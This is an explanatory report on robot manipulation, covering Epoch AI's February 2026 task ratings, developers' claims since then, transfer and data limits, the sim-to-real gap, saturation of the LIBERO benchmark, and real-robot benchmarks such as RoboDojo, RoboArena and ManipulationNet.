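Without fine-tuning, the pretrained policy never beat the single-task policy in eight comparisons on real robots. It was worse in three and indistinguishable in the other five. The team later found an error in how it had scaled the pretraining data, which may have hurt this policy's performance. Fine-tuning did not always work either. In one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned robot stayed in its starting position in 89 of 200 attempts.

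This is better evidence than a video, because it isolates the effect of pretraining. It suggests that in mid-2025 broad pretraining reduced the number of demonstrations needed for a new task but did not remove the need for them. Physical Intelligence claims to have gone further with π0.7. In its tests, the general model matched the reinforcement-learning specialists on laundry, espresso and box building without any fine-tuning. But π0.7's training data included those tasks and recordings of the specialists doing them, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model handles new tasks.

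### Epoch AI's ratings in February 2026

Rivière and Denain assessed 14 tasks for Epoch AI, 11 of which involve manipulation. They looked at reliability, speed, cost and transfer, and gave each task one of five ratings. "Early research stage" means robots have performed only fragments of the task. "Significant limits in lab" means they have shown individual skills under severe constraints. "Validated in lab" means they have shown most of the required abilities with reasonable reliability in controlled conditions. "Pilot deployment" means real use in a limited area or for a limited purpose, and "production deployment" requires proven economic value.

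| Manipulation task | Rating, February 2026 | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Picking and moving varied items | Production deployment | Amazon's Vulcan and Boston Dynamics' Stretch work in real warehouses |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor | Validated in lab | A humanoid from Figure worked for an hour in an uncut video |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | Several robots fold simple garments, and one folds towels commercially |
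| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Physical Intelligence's π0.5 tidied rooms in unfamiliar homes |
| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | Robots plug cables into sockets that are easy to reach |
| Inserting small objects | Significant limits in lab | Robots use particular keys and put earphones in a case |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Different robots load dishwashers and wipe counters |
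| Watering plants | Significant limits in lab | A robot waters plants but spills and wets the leaves |
| Taking out the rubbish | Significant limits in lab | Robots carry bags but don't remove them from a bin or close them |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research stage | A robot positions one kind of plank |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research stage | Robots grill meat and make a sandwich |

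In February, warehouse picking was past the pilot stage, and every other manipulation task was still in the laboratory. The Vulcan robot handles items from books to bags of Skittles at close to human speed, but it works in an area without people and barely moves around. The Stretch robot unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than a person, but an employee must first bring it to the right place.

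The ratings depend partly on how Rivière and Denain defined each task. For cooking, they require a robot to learn a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations, which is much harder than making one dish well. They acknowledge that the cooking task is harder than their furniture task. Taking out the rubbish gets a better rating than cooking largely because it is simpler.

Laundry has the best numbers, though they all come from the developers. DYNA Robotics claims a 99.4% success rate for its 24-hour napkin-folding run, or about five failures in 850 napkins. It also estimates that the robot works at roughly 60% of human speed. The robot averaged about 100 seconds per napkin, so this would mean a person takes about a minute, which seems slow unless the fold is elaborate. DYNA's commercial work is perhaps more convincing. The company says its robot folded over 200,000 towels for ten business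 clients in three months, and that 99% passed a quality check. However, towels vary much less in shape than a household's laundry does.

Within a few months, Physical Intelligence reported a 95% success rate on T-shirts and shorts and an average of about 52% on the Robot Olympics tasks, which include using a key and turning a shirt inside out. Both figures are the company's own. The gap between them illustrates that a robot's success rate depends mostly on the task.

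Robots can also perform some tasks that require small, precise movements. Google DeepMind trained a robot to lace shoes using 2,000 demonstrations of an easy version of the task and 3,000 of a messier one. It succeeded 70% of the time on the easy version and 40% on the messier one. A policy from the Chinese company ByteDance threads laces through eyelets and succeeds 83% of the time. Skild AI has shown a robot putting earphones into their charging case the right way round, though the magnets probably helped. None of these developers showed the skill working on a different product.

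Another Chinese company, the battery maker CATL, claims 99% reliability at human speed for humanoid robots that push connectors into battery packs. If accurate, this is one of the more impressive results in the assessment, because the connectors hang from cables that twist and sag. Rivière and Denain still rate PC cabling three levels below production, because a PC case is cramped and blocks the cameras' view of part of the work.

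### What developers have shown since February

The laundry rating is the most likely to have changed. On 30 July 2026, the Californian company Sunday Robotics announced ACT-2, the policy for its wheeled home robot, Memo. According to News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026), the company reports a 99.1% success rate at folding clothes in homes the robot had never entered, with garments it had not specifically trained on. The garments ranged from baby clothes to 8XL shirts. Sunday tested in employees' homes and rented flats for several months.

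The difference between 95% and 99.1% matters a lot to the robot's owner. If a basket holds 30 items and each fold succeeds or fails independently, nearly four baskets in five would contain at least one failure at 95%, compared with about one in four at 99.1%. But the 99.1% figure comes from tests the company designed itself, and outsiders can't compare it with Physical Intelligence's 95% because the garments, homes and standards for a good fold were all different. Sunday's chief executive, Tony Zhao, makes the same complaint about the whole field: "Each demo is a different robot, setting, and object".

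A pilot rating requires real use as well as a high score in test homes, and there is some evidence of real use. Nakamura (中村, 2026) reports in *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業*, a column for the Japanese site WirelessWire News, that robots from Weave Robotics fold laundry at a San Francisco laundry shop using Physical Intelligence's models. This account comes from the two companies and doesn't include a success rate or a count of human interventions. But if the robots fold customers' ordinary clothes, "pilot deployment" now seems a fairer description of laundry folding than "validated in lab".

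Robots have also improved at taking out the rubbish, though probably not by a whole level. In February, Rivière and Denain knew of no robot that had removed a bag from an indoor bin. π0.7 can now replace the bag in a bin without task-specific fine-tuning, but the full task also includes closing the bag and carrying it to an outdoor bin.

In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began offering its models to other companies over the internet. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) lists partners in cooking, farming, packing and manufacturing. One of them, Actor, runs a wheel loader that scoops material into a dump truck on a commercial site with nobody in the machine. Another, Almond, got its two-armed robot to smooth the edges of spacers for its own assembly after four days of work with the service. These examples broaden the range of jobs robots have attempted. They don't change the cooking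 or furniture ratings, because none of them shows a robot learning new recipes or building a product it has not seen.

Most of the robots using the service relied on remote computers to control their movements, and Physical Intelligence reports that some had trouble with their network connections, a problem that rarely appears in demonstrations. A one-second delay is a small annoyance when using a language model, but a robot holding a wet plate may need its next movement within a fraction of a second.

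### Why transfer matters more than speed

Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people at the tasks Rivière and Denain assessed. Figure's humanoid was about four times slower than an average worker on the conveyor. If it could work 20 hours a day, it would do as much as a person does in five hours, which might be worth paying for, depending on the robot's price. Speed matters even less at home, where a robot can spend all afternoon on one basket of washing if its owner is out.

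Poor transfer is much harder to work around than low speed, and is more likely to make a robot that does well in a demo impractical to use. If a robot needed even two hours of new demonstrations for every unfamiliar appliance, a factory with one machine could record them once and use the robot for years. A household would have to record them for the dishwasher, the washing machine and the coffee maker, and again whenever it replaced one of them, so loading the dishwasher by hand would probably be quicker.

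Developers have made more progress on some kinds of transfer than on others. The strongest evidence is for robots doing a known task in a new room. Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on data from around 104 homes, and it performed nearly as well in new homes as a version trained in those homes. Changes in an object's state may be harder to handle. A robot that has learned to load an empty dishwasher might fail with a nearly full one, and food that has dried onto a plate needs different treatment from fresh food. In February, Rivière and Denain found no tests of these variations.

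π0.7 provides the most striking result on transfer between robots. Physical Intelligence had collected its folding data mostly on small, light arms. It then asked the policy to fold T-shirts with two UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and heavier and for which it had no folding data at all. The policy succeeded 80% of the time. It also gripped the cloth differently, coming straight down instead of at the angle that human operators had used on the small arms.

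Ten experienced operators tried the same task by teleoperating the UR5e arms and succeeded 80.6% of the time. They had an average of 375 hours of practice on other robots but had never folded a shirt with these arms. The comparison is fair for first attempts, but it doesn't mean that the policy folds as well as a person. The arms were awkward to use and the operators would presumably have improved with practice, while a person using their own hands would hardly ever fail.

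The most contested kind of transfer is to new tasks. Physical Intelligence tested π0.7 on cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. With only a general instruction, the robot made a few false starts and finished part of the job, according to the company's announcement, *π0.7* (2026). It did much better when a person gave step-by-step instructions, such as "open the air fryer". Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) gives success rates of 5% without guidance and 95% with it.

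The developers then used the spoken instructions to train the model that breaks tasks into steps. After this, the robot did roughly as well without a coach as it had with one. This saves effort because talking a robot through a task is much easier than teleoperating it. The result also shows that π0.7 could already make most of the individual movements but couldn't put them in order for an unfamiliar appliance.

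Physical Intelligence searched π0.7's training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some material from DROID, a public robot dataset. It describes these episodes as quite different from the test. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in the DROID video a robot arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is most of the test task with a bottle in place of a sweet potato. π0.7 still had to transfer what it had learned to a different arm, room and set of camera angles, but the example is weaker evidence of generalization than it first appears.

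Physical Intelligence concedes that it can't easily establish which tasks are new to its model. This is the robotic version of contamination, and it will get worse as training sets grow. Exame points out that, without a standard benchmark, the company compared π0.7 only with its own earlier models. Those comparisons can show that the company's models are improving, but not how they compare with Sunday's or Figure's.

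Ai and colleagues provide better evidence about what produces transfer to unfamiliar tasks. They trained one version of π0.7 without the 20% of their robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. Both versions had the same amount of data, but the one without the varied tasks did much worse on short, unfamiliar tasks. Variety therefore seems to matter separately from quantity. A company that collected another thousand hours of T-shirt folding might see very little improvement on other tasks.

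General language models might eventually supply the planning that robot policies lack. Anthropic tested language models as supervisors that could reject a vision-language-action policy's movements when they looked likely to fail. Overall, the combination did worse than the policy alone, though the best recent models came close to matching it. The strongest models did help on tasks the policy could not do alone. This fits the air fryer result, in which the robot could make the movements but needed someone to tell it the order.

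### Compute and the shortage of data

Epoch AI estimated that the largest robot manipulation models typically used about 1% of the training compute of frontier AI models in other domains, such as language. The estimate compares two trend lines on 6 August 2025, so it doesn't cover models from 2026, such as π0.7 and ACT-2.

Epoch AI estimated training compute for 26 manipulation models that had worked on real robots, then fitted a trend line to the 14 that were among the five largest at their release. Based on the 90% interval for that line alone, frontier models could have used from about 20 to about 400 times as much compute as the manipulation models. Epoch AI left out some important systems, including Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, because it couldn't estimate their compute well enough.

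The gap between individual models can be much wider. Training π0.5 took about 6 × 10²² arithmetic operations, by Epoch AI's estimate, while xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 8,000 times as many. Often, most of the compute behind a robot model went into training the language or vision model it is built on. Epoch AI counts that compute too, reasoning that it affects how the robot behaves. The most it found for robot-specific training was about 10²³ operations, for NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.5.

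Epoch AI thinks the main constraint on training compute for robot models is a shortage of robot data, with hardware possibly playing a part. Money is probably not the main constraint, since Google and NVIDIA build robot models and have enormous computing power. Developers of language models could start with text that people had already written, but someone has to produce nearly every hour of teleoperation data specially, on a physical robot. If developers find a way around the data shortage, they could increase training compute very quickly, and progress in manipulation might speed up without much warning from past trends.

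Human video may offer a way around the shortage of robot data. In August 2026, DYNA Robotics (2026) announced DYNA-2, which it says was pretrained on more than a million hours of video filmed from people's own viewpoint. That is around 600 times the hours of demonstrations the Toyota team used, although an hour of video without joint positions must be less useful to a robot than an hour of teleoperation. DYNA also claims to have shown the first true scaling law in robotics, meaning that results improve regularly as data grows. The Toyota team had already found steady gains from more pretraining data in 2025, in simulation and with data that came mostly from robots, so DYNA's claim to be first needs some qualification. If human video produces similar gains on real robots, the shortage of data will be much less of an obstacle.

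### Whether dexterity needs touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, doubts that video can be enough. He argues that human dexterity depends on touch, and that robots won't acquire it from data that doesn't include touch. A video of someone turning a key shows where the fingers go, but no amount of video shows how hard they press or the slight resistance the person feels when the key is crooked.

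Physical Intelligence's results are the main evidence that robots can do tasks that seem to require a sense of touch without having one. The creator of the Robot Olympics chose tasks that he expected to be too hard for robots with only cameras and simple grippers. He thought that turning a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensing. When he visited the company, he learned that its robots had none, and he told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what vision and simple grippers could do. He said the developers had solved the problem by adding more demonstrations.

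Cameras can supply some of the missing information about force. A wrist camera can show cloth stretching or peanut butter piling up in front of a knife. The joint positions may help too. When a gripper pushes against something solid, the arm stops short of its target position, and a policy could learn to use that difference.

Brooks's argument fails if he means that a robot without touch sensors can't do this kind of task at all. It is more plausible as a claim that such a robot would be unreliable and would struggle to apply what it learned to new objects. Physical Intelligence's robot was about five times slower than a person with a key and appears to have trained on the same locks it opened. The task was also one of a set with an average success rate of about 52%. A robot can memorise the right movement for one lock, but touch could matter much more with an unfamiliar, slightly stiff lock,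 where the robot would have to respond to resistance it had not met before.

Unfamiliar keys and locks would test the dispute better than laundry, because cloth tolerates imprecise handling and much of what happens to it is visible. An experiment could train two otherwise identical policies, one with touch sensors and one without, and test both on them. If the policy without touch did as well after enough demonstrations, Brooks would be wrong about the importance of touch. If it levelled off while the other kept improving, developers collecting millions of hours of video would be leaving out data they need.

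## Testing robots in simulation

Simulation is an easy way to avoid the mismatched conditions that make different companies' laundry results impossible to compare. Every policy can attempt the same task from the same starting position thousands of times, without anyone having to reset the objects by hand. But simulated results are useful only if they help researchers predict how physical robots will perform. The difference between a policy's results in simulation and on a physical robot is called the sim-to-real gap, and it varies widely between tests.

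### How a simulated test works

*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) presents a simulated test for the SO-101, a 3D-printed robot arm whose parts cost about $120 to $150. Hickok scanned the room around a real arm and rebuilt it in simulation software, then added 138 household objects made with tools that turn pictures into 3D models. About 60 of them are copies of real objects, with their appearance and physical properties adjusted to match.

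Each attempt, or episode, starts with an arrangement of objects and an instruction such as "Place the flower pot next to the bottle opener". Hickok checked the spacing in every arrangement to make sure the task was possible. About half the episodes keep the standard appearance, and the rest change the background and the robot's colour. Most of the training examples also vary the lighting and camera positions. Without this variety, a policy could learn to rely on something irrelevant, such as a shadow that always falls in the same place.

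The physics engine, which calculates how objects move, runs 240 times a second. The policy acts 30 times a second, so the engine runs eight steps for each action. The policy receives images from an overhead camera and a wrist camera, and the positions of the arm's joints.

The simulator stores the position of every object, so a simple rule can determine whether the robot succeeded. The flower pot must have moved at least an inch and must end up within two inches of the bottle opener, with the robot no longer touching it. These conditions must hold for five seconds. The robot fails if it moves any other object by more than an inch or takes longer than 30 seconds. The full test has 916 episodes, and a policy's score is its average success rate over 15 combinations of task and object familiarity.

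### What physics engines model badly

Contact is probably the hardest thing to simulate. A real fingertip flattens slightly against a mug, and the pressure spreads over an area. Most physics engines treat the fingertip and the mug as rigid and calculate forces at a few points. They usually reduce friction to one or two numbers per surface, although a real mug is more slippery when wet. These approximations hardly matter when a robot pushes a box, but they can affect whether a simulated key turns or jams.

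Soft materials are hard to simulate because every part of them can move separately. A physics engine has to divide a shirt into many small connected pieces, which is slow and still only approximate. Hickok's test uses only rigid objects, and in *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) also restrict their test to rigid objects on a table, so neither test covers laundry. Yang and colleagues say that their test also underrepresents tasks that need precise force or involve complicated friction.

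Simulated sensors also work better than real ones. A simulated camera produces a sharp image without delay, while a real one has glare, blur and delay. Developers can add artificial noise, but they have to guess what kind and how much.

Even the arm may move differently. Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025), in *REALM*, replayed the movements of a real arm in simulation and found that the simulated arm followed a different path. They then adjusted 14 numbers describing friction and inertia in its seven joints to minimise the sum of

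‖q_real − q_sim‖²

over all time steps, where q is the list of joint angles. This brought the two paths much closer together.

Simulations can also get simple properties wrong, such as an object's weight. Hickok's real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one, so the real robot often knocked it out of place, which counts as a failure. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 policy put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated attempts but only three of nine real ones.

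Learned world simulators don't need physics specified by hand. They are world models, like the one that supplies π0.7's goal pictures, and the policy being tested responds to each camera image they predict as if it were real. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained on recordings of real robots, including some handling rope and piles of small objects. It ran stably for more than ten minutes on one consumer graphics card, and the paper reports a strong correlation between policies' results in the simulator and on real robots. Learned simulators could be very useful for testing robots on soft materials. But Sedlacek and colleagues point out that they don't guarantee correct physics and don't let testers precisely control an object's mass or the lighting. Hickok also cites research showing that such models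 often predict success for attempts known to have failed. And because learned simulators don't store object positions, a person or another model has to judge success from the images.

### How LIBERO became saturated

LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a single robot arm, came out in 2023 and became the most widely used manipulation benchmark. Most papers report results on four groups of ten tasks. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) counted 79 papers with LIBERO results in March 2026 alone. The best published scores they found were 99.8%, 100% and 99.5% on the three groups of shorter tasks and 98.8% on the group of longer ones.

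At this level, luck in training can matter as much as a better method. In *MINERVA*, Sendai, Matsushima and Iwasawa (2026) trained the same policy three times with different random starting values, and its average score ranged from 94.6% to 96.75%. Jiang and colleagues found that the published scores were enough to prove statistical significance for only 19.8% of claimed LIBERO records. Some of the others may be real improvements, but most papers publish only averages, which often aren't enough to tell.

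Sendai and colleagues also looked for the smallest policy that could still do well on LIBERO. One with 0.54 million parameters scored 95.1%, compared with a reported 97.5% for a version of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 that is about 7,700 times as large. Instead of a written instruction, the small policy gets a number identifying one of the 40 tasks. When they changed which number went with which task, a slightly larger version fell from 96.75% to about chance. A policy can therefore do very well on LIBERO by memorising the 40 tasks and using the instruction only to choose between them. A more capable policy would also do well, so a high score doesn't distinguish between the two.

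*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests this by changing the camera position, the robot's starting position, the wording, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the arrangement of objects. These results come from several papers, so small differences between policies may not mean much:

| Policy | Original LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | about 77% | 15.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.6% |
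| MINERVA, several sizes | 95–97% | 46–56% |
| π0.5 | 97.5% | 85.7% |
| ΔWAM | 98.2% | 87.8% |

Apart from OpenVLA, the policies score within about three points of each other on the original test, but their scores span more than 30 points on LIBERO-Plus. Success rates also depend on the kind of change. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 93.3% of the time with new backgrounds, but 56.4% with a moved camera and 31.9% when the arm started in a different position.

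*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changes the objects, their positions, the wording or the task itself. Sendai and colleagues note that these changes reduced standard models' success to nearly zero. *LIBERO-PRO* attributes LIBERO scores above 90% largely to memorisation. That explanation is convincing for the tiny policies but probably too broad for π0.5, which kept most of its score on LIBERO-Plus.

LIBERO-Plus may not remain useful for long either. *ΔWAM* (2026) reported the 87.8% in the table about a year after the benchmark appeared. Changing an old test can make policies' scores differ again, but developers will then start working on the changed version.

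### Training and testing in the same simulator

LIBERO policies learn from demonstrations recorded in the same simulator used to test them. The training data already includes the simulator's textures, camera angles and the way its objects slide, so the test never exposes the policies to the sim-to-real gap. Policies can also learn habits that depend on flaws in the simulated physics. For example, if a simulated gripper can hold a cup by its edge, a policy can succeed without learning a better grip.

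A policy may score lower on LIBERO-Plus because it has become too specialised to the original test, or simply because the changed scenes are harder or less familiar. Jiang and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, in which a robot attempts five tasks in a row. In training, the blocks can start anywhere within a range, but in the official test they always start in the same places. When the researchers moved the blocks within the training range, one leading policy's average fell from 4.17 completed tasks to 3.14. The new positions were no less familiar than the official ones, so the policy had probably become too specialised to the official layout.

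In the same experiment on LIBERO, new starting positions from the official generator changed success rates by less than one percentage point. This result is more reassuring because it means the policies had not memorised exact positions, though some may have memorised the tasks.

Training policies in a different setting from the test makes their scores easier to compare only if everyone does it. SIMPLER, an earlier benchmark whose simulated environments are called SimplerEnv, was meant to test policies trained on real robots, but it doesn't restrict the training data. Jiang and colleagues recorded 120 demonstrations per task in simulation, in almost the same conditions as the test, and trained a very small policy for each task. Together, these policies succeeded in 91 of 96 attempts, compared with 92 for a much larger model with broad pretraining. The scores alone don't show that the small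 policies were trained so close to the test conditions.

X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a partial solution. Developers may train policies in the simulator, but only in a virtual room with green walls. The policies are then tested in different simulated surroundings, with different objects, lighting and instructions. The best of four policies succeeded 53.9% of the time in familiar conditions and 34.3% in unfamiliar ones. Comparing these rates shows how much the policy benefits from familiar conditions, although training and testing still use the same physics engine.

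### RoboLab's solution

Yang and colleagues trained their policies only on data from real robots and used simulation only for testing. The data came from DROID, the public dataset that also contained the air fryer recording. The simulated arm and cameras copy those of the DROID robot, so a policy can work in the simulator without being trained in it.

The benchmark, RoboLab-120, has 120 tasks in which the robot picks up and places objects. A task's difficulty score is its number of steps plus up to three points for the hardest skill it requires. Putting a banana in a bowl takes one step and only requires recognising the objects, which adds no points, so it scores 1. Tasks scoring up to 2 count as simple, 3 or 4 as moderate, and 5 or more as complex.

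In results Yang and colleagues published in April 2026, π0.5 was the best of five policies, with a success rate of 28.0%. This fell to 15.3% when they made the instructions vaguer. A version of the same model scored 97.5% on LIBERO. The tasks are different, but the gap suggests how much LIBERO policies benefit from practising in the test environment.

NVIDIA's leaderboard now has many more entries. These are the top five, with π0.5 for comparison:

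| Entry | Simple | Moderate | Complex | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | 86.8% | 87.7% | 79.1% | 86.0% |
| SenseNova-RoboRSI | 59.4% | 56.2% | 50.6% | 57.1% |
| Lakeside | 57.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 51.0% |
| BiMind v0.5 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 32.4% | 49.2% |
| Praxis-1 | 46.9% | 47.9% | 40.0% | 46.2% |
| π0.5 | 29.7% | 31.5% | 13.5% | 28.0% |

The best RoboLab score has tripled within months. The benchmark still separates the leading systems well, with 40 points between first and fifth place, but another system as good as AMP1 would leave little room for higher scores. NVIDIA has paused submissions while it revises the process.

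The two leading entries are agents built on language models, and Hickok's results suggest why they do well. The best system on SO-101 Bench combines OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which writes code to control the arm, with a learned policy called Galaxea 0.5, which does the grasping. It scored 83.2%, compared with 61.4% for the best learned policy alone. On tasks that required turning an object to fit a tight space, it succeeded 75% of the time, while no learned policy alone exceeded 17%. The benefit of using a language model was much clearer here than when Anthropic used language models to supervise a policy.

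Simulated tests commonly pause the world while an agent thinks, which hides how slow the agent is. On Hickok's real robot, where the arm also waited for the agent to think, a typical attempt took the agent 197 seconds, compared with 38 seconds for Galaxea 0.5. That delay may not matter for tidying a table, but it would matter a lot if an object were rolling off the table.

NVIDIA says that RoboLab's rankings strongly correlate with RoboArena's, which come from real robots. The evidence in Yang and colleagues' paper is thin, because only four policies had results on both tests. Their order was identical, which would happen by chance once in 24 times, but the linear correlation was lower, at 0.68. Three of the four policies came from Physical Intelligence, and none was an agent like the two that now lead RoboLab. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether AMP1 would also come first on real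 robots.

### Predicting a ranking and predicting a success rate

Hickok's most useful experiment, from October 2026, tested five systems on 45 arrangements of objects, first in simulation and then on the real arm with the objects in matching positions. None of the systems had trained on real data from Hickok's setup.

| System | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real robot | Difference in percentage points |
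|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 of 45 | 29 of 45 | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 of 45 | 24 of 45 | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 of 45 | 11 of 45 | 31 |
| π0.5 | 22 of 45 | 8 of 45 | 31 |
| MolmoAct2 | 11 of 45 | 7 of 45 | 9 |

The systems rank in the same order in both columns, but every system did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 points. Simulated and real attempts at the same arrangement had the same outcome 56% to 91% of the time, depending on the system. Of all 225 pairs, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only in reality. Hickok concludes that comparisons between policies carry over to the real robot, but that simulated success rates are best read as an upper limit on real ones.

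The perfect ranking is partly luck. On the real robot, π0.5 beat MolmoAct2 by one success, so a second run could easily have reversed them. Mean maximum rank violation gives little weight to mistakes between such closely matched policies. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any other that simulation ranked on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences across policies. Hickok's result was zero. If simulation had swapped π0.5 and MolmoAct2, the result would have been only about 0.009, because their real success rates differ by two percentage points. The 95% interval extends to 0.169, which would allow some fairly serious ranking mistakes.

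Other simulated tests have matched real results more closely. Sedlacek and colleagues compared nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated attempts by three policies and found similar average progress through the tasks in both. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (Cui, Rayyan and colleagues, 2026) used a fast simulator with plain graphics. Its picking policy succeeded about 80% of the time in simulation, 79% to 83% on three of four real robots, and 70% on the fourth. A version of π0.5 succeeded 21% of the time in simulation and 25% in reality.

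The policies in both of these studies learned from real data, whereas Hickok's were trained in the same simulator used to test them. That training may have raised their simulated scores and so explain part of Hickok's larger gap, which would support RoboLab's approach. But the tasks and robots also differed. Cui and colleagues also used their simulator to refine the policy, so the close match they found may not hold for other policies.

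A simulator that agrees with real results in one study may not agree with them in the next. SIMPLER's developers showed that its rankings could match real ones, but Hickok cites a later study of three simulators, with 1,115 real attempts, in which SIMPLER's agreement with the real ranking was weak.

A developer choosing between two policies needs only a correct ranking. A ranking can also show that this year's best policy is better than last year's, but not by how much. Suppose MolmoAct2 had been the best policy of 2025 and π0.5 the best of 2026. Simulation would have ranked them correctly but greatly exaggerated the improvement, with success rising from 24% to 49% in simulation and from 16% to 18% on the real robot.

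To measure a trend, researchers need real success rates, or a sim-to-real gap stable enough to correct for. The curve behind the ECI uses the logarithm of the odds of success. If moving to a real robot always reduced this by the same amount, the real-world test would be a harder version of the simulated one, and gains in simulation would still measure gains in ability, even if the gap in percentage points differed between policies. In Hickok's data the reduction ranges from about 0.6 to 1.5, but with only 45 attempts per system, that much variation could be chance. Finding out whether the gap is stable would take larger paired trials, repeated on real robots as new kinds of policy appear.

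## Testing robots on real hardware

Testing on a physical robot removes the sim-to-real gap, but every attempt takes someone's time, and no two attempts start in exactly the same way. Benchmarks handle these problems differently. RoboDojo, released in July 2026, uses a standard test station to keep almost everything about the setup the same. RoboArena has volunteers compare policies in scenes they choose, and ManipulationNet supplies identical objects to laboratories that want to take part.

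### What happens in one trial

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test station built around a white table 1.2 metres square. Black curtains keep out daylight, three LED strips light the table, and rigid mounts hold two robot arms and a camera in fixed positions. If the camera moved slightly, a policy's score could drop even though the policy hadn't changed.

In a bowl-stacking test, an operator lays a see-through picture of the correct starting arrangement over the live camera view, then moves the bowls until the two match. This takes about 14 seconds for a scene with five objects. The operator then starts the policy from a touchscreen, and the robot works until a time limit of 1.5 times the length of a slow human demonstration. The operator stops the robot if it is about to hit the table or itself. One policy, DM0, moved so erratically that someone had to watch it closely.

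Three people then score the video without knowing which policy they are watching. They record whether the robot finished the task and give partial credit for completed steps. The benchmark averages their scores. Someone also has to put the bowls back before the next attempt.

The test has 18 tasks with ten trials each. Running it with π0.5 took 202 minutes, or about 67 seconds per trial, which is quick for physical testing. That time excludes scoring, which requires 540 separate judgements of videos, and collecting the training data. Four operators recorded 100 demonstrations of every task, about 18 hours in total, so that each policy could learn the tasks before being tested.

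Results vary somewhat even at a standard station. The team tested three policies three times each, and their overall success rates had standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points, no more than chance alone would produce with this many trials. Results on single tasks varied much more. When π0.5 was tested on storing an object in a safe, two of the three ten-trial rounds had the same number of successes, and the third differed by four.

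### Volunteers and standard kits

At a fixed station, a difference in results probably comes from the policies, but the station covers only a few tasks on one kind of table. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives up standard scenes to get more variety. A volunteer with the right robot arm requests two policies from a central server, which picks them at random and doesn't name them. The volunteer arranges any scene, writes any instruction, and runs both policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions. The volunteer then scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100, says which was better, and explains why.

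One standard way to turn these preferences into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy an ability θ:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_A − θ_B))).

If policy A is rated 1 point higher than policy B, it should win about 73% of the time. The ECI uses the same curve, but compares a model with a benchmark instead of a second policy. Atreya and colleagues also developed a version that estimates task difficulty, because they learn little from a comparison if both policies nearly always fail.

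RoboArena tested its method with seven robot policies at seven universities. In each of 612 comparisons, a volunteer compared two policies on a task, then ran the other five on the same task. The resulting 4,284 attempts gave a full ranking to check the method against. Rankings from the pairs alone were closer to this full ranking than those from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The check favours RoboArena somewhat, since the pairs and the full ranking used the same scenes. But it also suggests that a small set of fixed tasks can put general-purpose policies in the wrong order.

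RoboArena works only for policies that can control one particular arm, whereas ManipulationNet standardises the objects and lets each laboratory use its own robot. *ManipulationNet* (Chen, Kimble and colleagues, 2026) argues that no earlier benchmark was physically realistic, open to everyone and trustworthy at once. Competitions, for example, are realistic and trustworthy, but few teams can travel to them. Sending out standard objects isn't enough to make results trustworthy, because a laboratory could film 50 attempts and publish only the best one.

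ManipulationNet registers every trial with a central server before it starts and limits how many trials a team can run in a given period. The server sends a one-time code that must be visible in the team's video of the trial, which shows that the video wasn't recorded earlier. At random moments during the trial, the server requests a hash of the current frame. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one byte, so the team can't edit the video afterwards. A central committee then scores the video. These checks establish when the video was made and that it is complete, but they don't by themselves prove that a policy, rather than a person, was controlling the robot.

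One of ManipulationNet's first tasks is putting steel pegs of five shapes into holes, with a gap of 3, 1, 0.1 or 0.02 millimetres around the peg. This could be very useful for measuring long-term progress. A result such as "robots could manage 0.1 millimetres in 2026 and 0.02 in 2028" would be easy to understand without a statistical model, and the tightest holes should keep the test from saturating quickly. However, the early results come from methods built for single tasks, so there is no series of results to compare over time yet. Results will also depend on the whole robot, including its gripper and sensors, which makes it harder to tell how much of an improvement came from the policy.

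*ManipArena* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes another real-robot benchmark, made for a competition at the computer vision conference CVPR. Its 20 tasks call for reasoning about objects and space, and some require the robot to move around. It comes with 10,812 demonstrations, or about 540 per task, more than five times as many as RoboDojo provides. A policy might well do better on ManipArena simply because it had more examples to learn from.

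### RoboDojo's results

RoboDojo has 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones. The simulated tasks cover five abilities: coping with changed surroundings, acting precisely, completing long sequences of steps, using memory, and following instructions for tasks that were not in the training data. As of 3 July 2026, the best of 30 policies, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 76% for expert teleoperators using virtual-reality controllers.

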